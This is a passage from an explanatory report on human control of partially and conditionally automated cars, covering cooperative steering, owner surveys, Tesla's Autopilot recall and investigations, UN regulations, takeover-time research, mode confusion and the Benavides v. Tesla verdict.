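A light push of 1 newton metre turns the wheel 2° from the software's target angle if *k* is 0.5 newton metres per degree, but only 0.5° if *k* is 2. The stiffness therefore acts much like the weight α in the blending formula for remote operators, except that the driver can feel through the wheel how far her plan differs from the software's.

High stiffness makes the car seem to fight the driver, a complaint Mueller and colleagues found about some systems that technically stay on. Low stiffness makes the car easy to overrule, but its guidance may be too faint to notice. Some carmakers have the motor resist strongly when the driver first turns the wheel, then quickly give way as she continues. This probably helps prevent an accidental knock from steering the car while still allowing deliberate steering.

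Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a broader model in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a 2003 NASA report that compares an automated vehicle to a horse. A rider with tight reins directs the horse closely, while one with loose reins lets it choose its footing and follow the path. The rider can shift gradually between the two, and rider and horse feel each other's movements through the reins and saddle. A switch that turns lane centring fully on or off doesn't allow this gradual shift. But a horse will usually avoid a tree even if its rider is daydreaming, while a partially automated car may not detect every obstacle. Loosening control is therefore riskier in the car, and the driver needs some other way to know when to take more control.

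### What owners say they would do

Mueller and her co-authors surveyed 1,260 owners who used partial automation, either with cooperative steering (Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist) or without it (Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise). Each owner watched three videos filmed in a car of their own brand and answered questions about what they would do. One video showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup truck and trailer that were right on the lane line. In the third, the truck and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

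Owners of cooperative systems were 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane on the clear road, 26 per cent more likely when passing the steady truck, and 29 per cent when passing the swerving one. They were also 40 per cent less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady truck, and 48 per cent beside the swerving one. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about how they would use their hands.

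The absolute differences in hands-free driving are small. Beside the swerving truck, roughly 10 per cent of the noncooperative group and 5 per cent of the cooperative group said they would keep their hands off the wheel. Much of the gap comes from Nissan owners, at 3 per cent. Ford owners, at 7 per cent, were close to Tesla owners, at 9 per cent. The analysis accounted for how often people usually drove hands-free, but with only two systems of each kind, the survey can't separate the effect of cooperative steering from other differences between the brands and their customers. It also recorded people's intentions rather than their actual driving.

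Most owners in every group, including Tesla and GM owners, believed that their system stayed on while they steered, so their beliefs about the design can't easily explain why their answers differed. Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that people may become less willing to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system. A Tesla driver has to switch it back on, while GM's can resume only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering. Owners could learn to avoid this nuisance without understanding how the system responds to steering.

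Many owners also misunderstood whether their system allowed hands-free driving. Some 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought they could take their hands off the wheel for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required them to keep hold of it. 59 per cent of GM owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners did not realise that their systems were designed for long periods of hands-free driving.

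Drivers may be reluctant to accept cooperative steering as a way to keep them active. Between 66 and 76 per cent of each group preferred to let the system handle the steering, and only 13 to 18 per cent preferred to be involved. There is also little steering for drivers to share on a straight road. Mueller and colleagues think some drivers might need a design that requires them to keep steering, but acknowledge that no one yet knows how to make that feel natural on such roads.

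### Tesla's recall

Tesla had to redesign its safeguards after an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 12 December 2023, the company filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot, which covered more than two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might, in certain circumstances, be insufficient for a system that a human has to supervise constantly.

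Owners received the remedy as a software update. According to the part of the recall notice that Teslarati quotes, the update added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. It would also eventually suspend drivers from using the feature if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive. Tesla strengthened its warnings and extended lockouts but did not restrict the feature to highways.

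NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how permissively Autopilot operated, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. A warning 20 seconds after the driver looked away would have come too late to prevent many of these crashes.

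According to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers' own steering more than competitors' systems did, which discouraged drivers from taking part. This supports the argument for cooperative steering, but the crash counts do not show how much the resistance contributed to crashes, or whether cars using Autopilot crashed more often per mile than similar cars without it.

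When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new one into whether the recall remedy had worked, because updated cars had also crashed and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns, Quartz reported. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers who find the safeguard most annoying are therefore probably the least likely to use it.

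Tesla has since relied more on its cabin camera and less on steering-wheel input. From 2024, drivers using its Full Self-Driving system no longer had to keep nudging the wheel if they kept their eyes on the road. That avoids many of the needless warnings in the IIHS study, as long as the camera judges attention correctly. But in December 2025, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that the latest version would allow drivers to text, depending on traffic. Partial automation requires drivers to supervise the car all the time, which they can't do while texting.

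In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Electrek reports that the case involves nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or fog obscures the cameras' view. A safeguard that monitors only the driver can't detect this loss of visibility or warn the driver about it.

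### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), which the European Union applies, was written specifically for partial automation, which it calls driver control assistance. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, give escalating warnings if she is not, and stop if she doesn't respond.

Regulators are relaxing some limits on what the car may do. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel for these manoeuvres on motorways, but would need them on the wheel elsewhere, including in cities. The working party sent the text to a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed the text's improvements to driver monitoring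 but warned that the new freedoms might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

The UN rules conflict with the IIHS criteria, which require the driver to start or confirm every lane change. The institute wants drivers involved in decisions so that they have a reason to look at the traffic. Under the UN rules, the car could make the decision and leave the driver only to watch, which Bainbridge said people do badly.

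China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for partial automation in September 2025, intended to apply to new models from 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel and when they take their eyes off the road. The ministry had told carmakers in April 2025 not to exaggerate such systems in their advertising.

The United States has no federal standard for how a partially automated car must monitor its driver, or for whether the driver may take her hands off the wheel. Mueller and colleagues describe the technology as unregulated. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can seek a recall when it finds a safety defect, as it did with Autopilot, but it usually acts after people have been hurt. IIHS can pressure carmakers only through its ratings.

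The UN rules could also make hands-free driving easier. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal to let cars omit prompts to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car travels 36 metres in the second a driver might need to put her hands back on the wheel.

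## How control returns to the person, and who is blamed when it fails

Unlike someone supervising partial automation, a Level 3 driver may be reading the news when the car reaches a situation it can't handle. The car must then alert her with a takeover request, usually a sound and a message. Her time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit, such as a crash blocking the lane. Her takeover time is the time from the request until she first steers or brakes.

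### From the warning to a steady car

A takeover has several steps, and the driver can lose time or make a mistake at each of hers:

1. The car detects a limit, such as missing lane markings or an obstacle.
2. It issues the request.
3. The driver looks up.
4. She works out what is wrong and what the traffic around her is doing.
5. She puts her hands on the wheel and her foot on a pedal, and acts.
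6. She brings the car back to a steady course.

Takeover time ends at step 5. Many researchers define the first action as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so a driver can be counted as having taken over before she has avoided anything.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, used a typical emergency in their driving simulator. The car drove at 100 kilometres per hour and requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. At that speed it covers 27.8 metres a second, or 194 metres in the whole 7 seconds. If the car keeps its speed *v* until the driver brakes, *t* seconds after the request, she can stop in time only by slowing at

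*a* = *v* / (2(7 − *t*)).

| Driver starts to brake after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 56 m | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | 111 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

After 3 seconds she can brake firmly and stop. After 5 she needs an emergency stop, and after 6 ordinary tyres don't have enough grip to stop her in time, so she has to steer round the crash or hit it. A car that starts to slow down when it issues the request would give her more time.

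### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry.

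To find out what slows drivers down, Zhang and her co-authors compared conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
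| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five studies or fewer. The effect of holding a device is better supported. It is partly physical, because moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over.

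The researchers also fitted a formula for the logarithm of the takeover time, so the effects on the time itself multiply. It predicts 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is looking at a fixed screen when she hears an urgent request, with no other road users to consider. Holding the device instead multiplies this by 1.26, and having to take account of other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the prediction is 3.25 seconds, and at 100 kilometres per hour the car travels another 31 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds.

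These averages may be too optimistic for a commuter whose car has driven itself without trouble for months. In most of the studies, people took over repeatedly, and practice made them about a second faster. The averages also exclude drivers who failed to respond. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, and people who know they can't get hurt may not hurry. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't be used to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average one.

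It is hard to tell from an average how slow those drivers might be. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which young drivers in dense traffic, with no other task, took 3.52 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.17. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, about one driver in a hundred would take more than 7 seconds and would reach the obstacle before touching the controls.

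The same review cites 1,143 takeovers, reported by four car manufacturers, that took only 1.14 seconds on average. Drivers in such tests are usually trained and paid to watch the road, so this average is probably a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a novel would take over.

### When nobody is in a hurry

Many handovers will be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers in a simulator read a newspaper or monitor the system, then take over when prompted, with no emergency. Drivers responded more slowly when they had been reading, and their response times varied more.

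Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 miles per hour, the simulated car covered about 60 metres during the fastest response and 800 during the slowest. The slowest driver might have responded much sooner if there had been a lorry ahead. Zhang and her co-authors also distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they see a reason to.

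Eriksson advises letting drivers take back control at their own pace. A lead time of about 7 seconds, which comes from research on emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly even when the handover isn't urgent. A car following a planned route can announce the exit a minute ahead.

### Why a quick reaction can be a bad takeover

A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers respond fastest when they have the least time. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered sharply. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second has a shorter takeover time than one who checks her mirror and changes lanes after three, but the faster driver may hit a car in the next lane.

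Responding early still helps when everyone has the same time budget. In a simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 people each took over control nine times, with varying traffic and memory tasks. They had to pull out, pass a collision and return to their lane. They performed best and felt most comfortable when about 5 or 6 seconds remained after their first conscious response.

But everyone had the same 7 seconds, so the drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left were those who had responded within 1 or 2. People who respond that quickly may also be better at the manoeuvre. The result therefore doesn't show that a slower driver would do as well if the car gave her 5 or 6 seconds after her response. Testing this would require varying the time budget.

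In the experiment, drivers on a busier road braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. A more demanding memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how much time they felt they had. Asking drivers whether a warning came early enough may therefore miss some of the danger.

### Warnings in two stages

If people need different amounts of time, a fixed time budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and her co-authors propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds a buffer for the manoeuvre. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver likely to take 3 seconds would get 8.5 seconds, and one likely to take 6 would get 11.5. At 100 kilometres per hour, the slower driver's car would have to identify the need for a takeover 319 metres ahead. It could do that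 easily for a motorway exit on its map, but much less easily for a crash round a bend.

In their review, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which giving drivers more time to take over improves results at first but worsens them once the time becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to her film. The inverted U is a qualitative summary of studies with different methods, so it doesn't give a best number of seconds.

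A staged handover is meant to avoid this by using a separate signal for each thing the driver has to do. The first signal means she should get ready, for example by putting down her phone, and the second means she should start driving. She can then do the slow physical part before the situation is urgent. This helps only if the car can detect early that she may have to take over.

The choice of signal also matters, mainly because a driver who is reading a newspaper can easily miss a dashboard light. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a sound or a vibration helps, but that other changes to the signal make little difference. Signals that showed where the hazard was did not make drivers take over faster, though they might still help them choose the right manoeuvre. The researchers would prefer designers to train drivers, rule out handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible, and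 fit sensors with a longer range.

### If the driver does not respond

No warning will wake every driver, so a Level 3 car also needs a way to stop by itself. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, calls this a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the driver does not respond to the takeover request, the car must begin the manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

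At 100 kilometres per hour, the car covers 278 metres in those 10 seconds and another 96 while braking at the limit. At 130, the maximum the regulation has allowed since an amendment took effect in 2023, the total is about 520 metres. Such a stop works when the driver is asleep or the car is nearing the end of the mapped road. It takes far too long for an obstacle that comes into view 150 metres ahead, and the regulation separately requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

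Stopping is not always safe either. A car stopped in a motorway lane can cause a crash, and the waiting robotaxis in San Francisco blocked junctions. Stopping on the hard shoulder is better, but the car has to change lanes to get there, with nobody checking.

The first Level 3 cars offered to the public were large saloons. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with a system for the 7 Series in 2024. At launch, all three worked only in slow motorway traffic, at 60 kilometres per hour or less, where a gradual stop does little harm. Liang and colleagues report that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to resume control. Researchers have learned much less from ordinary owners' takeovers than from simulators, because there are so few cars and they operate in such narrow conditions.

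### Not knowing what the machine is doing

A takeover request at least alerts the driver to a change. Mode confusion can arise when she misses such a change, and the standard example involves a ship.

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the satellite antenna's cable had come apart soon after the ship left Bermuda. The navigation unit then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and doesn't correct for wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and showed "DR" on a small display. For some 34 hours the officers believed the position still came from satellites, while the autopilot steered the ship using the incorrect estimate.

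The unit had signalled its change of mode, but no one registered the signal, and the chart still showed the ship where it should have been. Drivers can make a similar mistake when pressing a pedal or turning the wheel switches off one function but not another. They can feel the car steering and assume that it will also brake.

Handovers add the risk that, for a moment, neither the person nor the machine is in control. A driver who touches the wheel may think the car is still steering when her touch has switched the automation off. Requiring a firmer, deliberate action would prevent some of these misunderstandings, but she would take longer to regain control in an emergency. Cooperative steering could avoid a gap in control.

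### Someone to blame

In her Brookings report, Heather Knight recommended leaving more control with a person when liability is at stake, because a human in the loop makes fault easier to assign. But that person may not have been able to prevent the accident, and a handover can hide this. If a car requests a takeover two seconds before a crash, the driver has less than the average takeover time, but a log may still show that the automation was off, or that the driver failed to respond, at the moment of impact.

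The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator is blamed for a complex system's failure despite having had little real control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that height and then returned control to them when flying was hardest, a combination that Bainbridge had warned of in 1983. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who designed this arrangement.

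Elish's term describes a pattern in case histories, but we can't infer from it how common the pattern is. Applying the term also takes judgement. A driver who was texting and had five clear seconds to brake is a poor example of someone without control, even if a bad design encouraged her to text.

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame in a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants considered hypothetical cases in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

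So people do not excuse machines in general, but they blame them less when the human has also done something wrong. This is the case in many crashes with partial automation, because the driver was supposed to be watching. Awad and his co-authors feared that juries would be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggested that national laws should set the safety standards instead. However, their participants judged short written cases, whereas a jury hears days of evidence about both sides.

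### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide the blame in a real case of this kind. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

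Nobody disputes that McGee had stopped watching the road, so the argument was about how much Tesla had contributed to that. Before the trial, Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* said the case centered on an old product liability question, how far a company must go to make its product foolproof. The court's opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, later found to have been staged, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons".

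Tesla put all the blame on McGee and said that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. If he still expected the car to brake for him, that would have been a form of mode confusion. Tesla could call this the driver's mistake, while the plaintiffs could argue that it was a predictable result of how the system worked and what the company had promised.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, which left most of the fault with McGee. He had already settled with the plaintiffs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the amounts that Tesla was to pay:

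| Award against Tesla | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides' estate | 19.5 |
| Compensation to Angulo | 23.1 |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | 200 |
| Total | 242.6 |

If the two compensation payments represent Tesla's 33 per cent share, the jury valued the whole loss at about 129 million dollars. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than cover its share of the loss, make up over four-fifths of the total award. WSHB, an American law firm writing from the defence side, called the verdict the first in the country to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

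The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, and Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, given that the jury found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

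In Florida, a bill by the state senator Tom Leek would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek notes that the bill died in committee in March 2026 but that he can file it again.

The case does not fit Knight's claim well. The human in the loop was plainly at fault, but a verdict still took more than six years because his fault did not settle whether the company was also at fault. His presence may even have made the case harder, because the plaintiffs had to argue about how Autopilot had influenced him.

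The case doesn't fit the moral crumple zone neatly either. McGee could have braked if he had been looking, and the jury did not put all the blame on him. It gave him the larger share, as one would expect from Awad's study when both driver and car have erred. But one verdict can't show that jurors went easy on the car, because there is no correct percentage to compare theirs with.

### Control that is worth the name

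A driver should be held responsible for what a car does only if she could understand what was happening and affect it. Having a steering wheel and a legal duty to use it is not enough. This is roughly the principle of meaningful human control, which spread from the debate about autonomous weapons.

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation written at Delft University of Technology, uses two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the outcome can be traced to a human being. In the philosophical account behind these conditions, that person has to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

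Both conditions can be met when nobody is steering. A car can track human reasons without commands from its passenger, and the person responsible for it may be an engineer. A driver with her hands on the wheel may still fail the tracing condition if the maker never gave her an accurate idea of when the automation stops working.

Suryana tried to build tracking into a car's software, interviewing experts and using the example of overtaking a cyclist. The passenger wants to make progress, the cyclist wants room, and a traffic rule may forbid crossing the line. The software scores possible paths by how well they serve each person's reasons and how evenly they do so. With invented scores, waiting behind the cyclist might get 0.2 for the passenger and 0.9 for the cyclist, and squeezing past might get 0.9 and 0.1. Passing slowly with plenty of room might get 0.8 for both, and the software would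 choose it even if the car had to cross the line briefly. Someone, probably outside the car, still has to decide how much weight the traffic rule gets.

The scoring works alongside the car's existing motion planner, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. Checking whether control is meaningful in practice is harder. In Suryana's simulator experiments, data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during particular interactions but could not establish tracing. A log can show that a driver braked after four seconds, but not whether she knew she was expected to intervene. Investigators would also have to ask what she had understood, and drivers have good reason to be guarded in their answers after a crash.

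The braking calculation helps show whether she could affect the outcome, which is the other half of the demand. With 7 seconds' notice at 100 kilometres per hour, a driver who responds in the average 2.72 seconds can stop by braking at 3.2 metres per second squared, so she has a real chance. With 3 seconds' notice, she would have to brake at nearly 50 metres per second squared. No car can do that, so it would make no sense to blame her for not stopping.

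One of the propositions Suryana submitted for debate with his dissertation is that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Level 3, whose selling point is that drivers can stop worrying about the road until the car signals them to take over.
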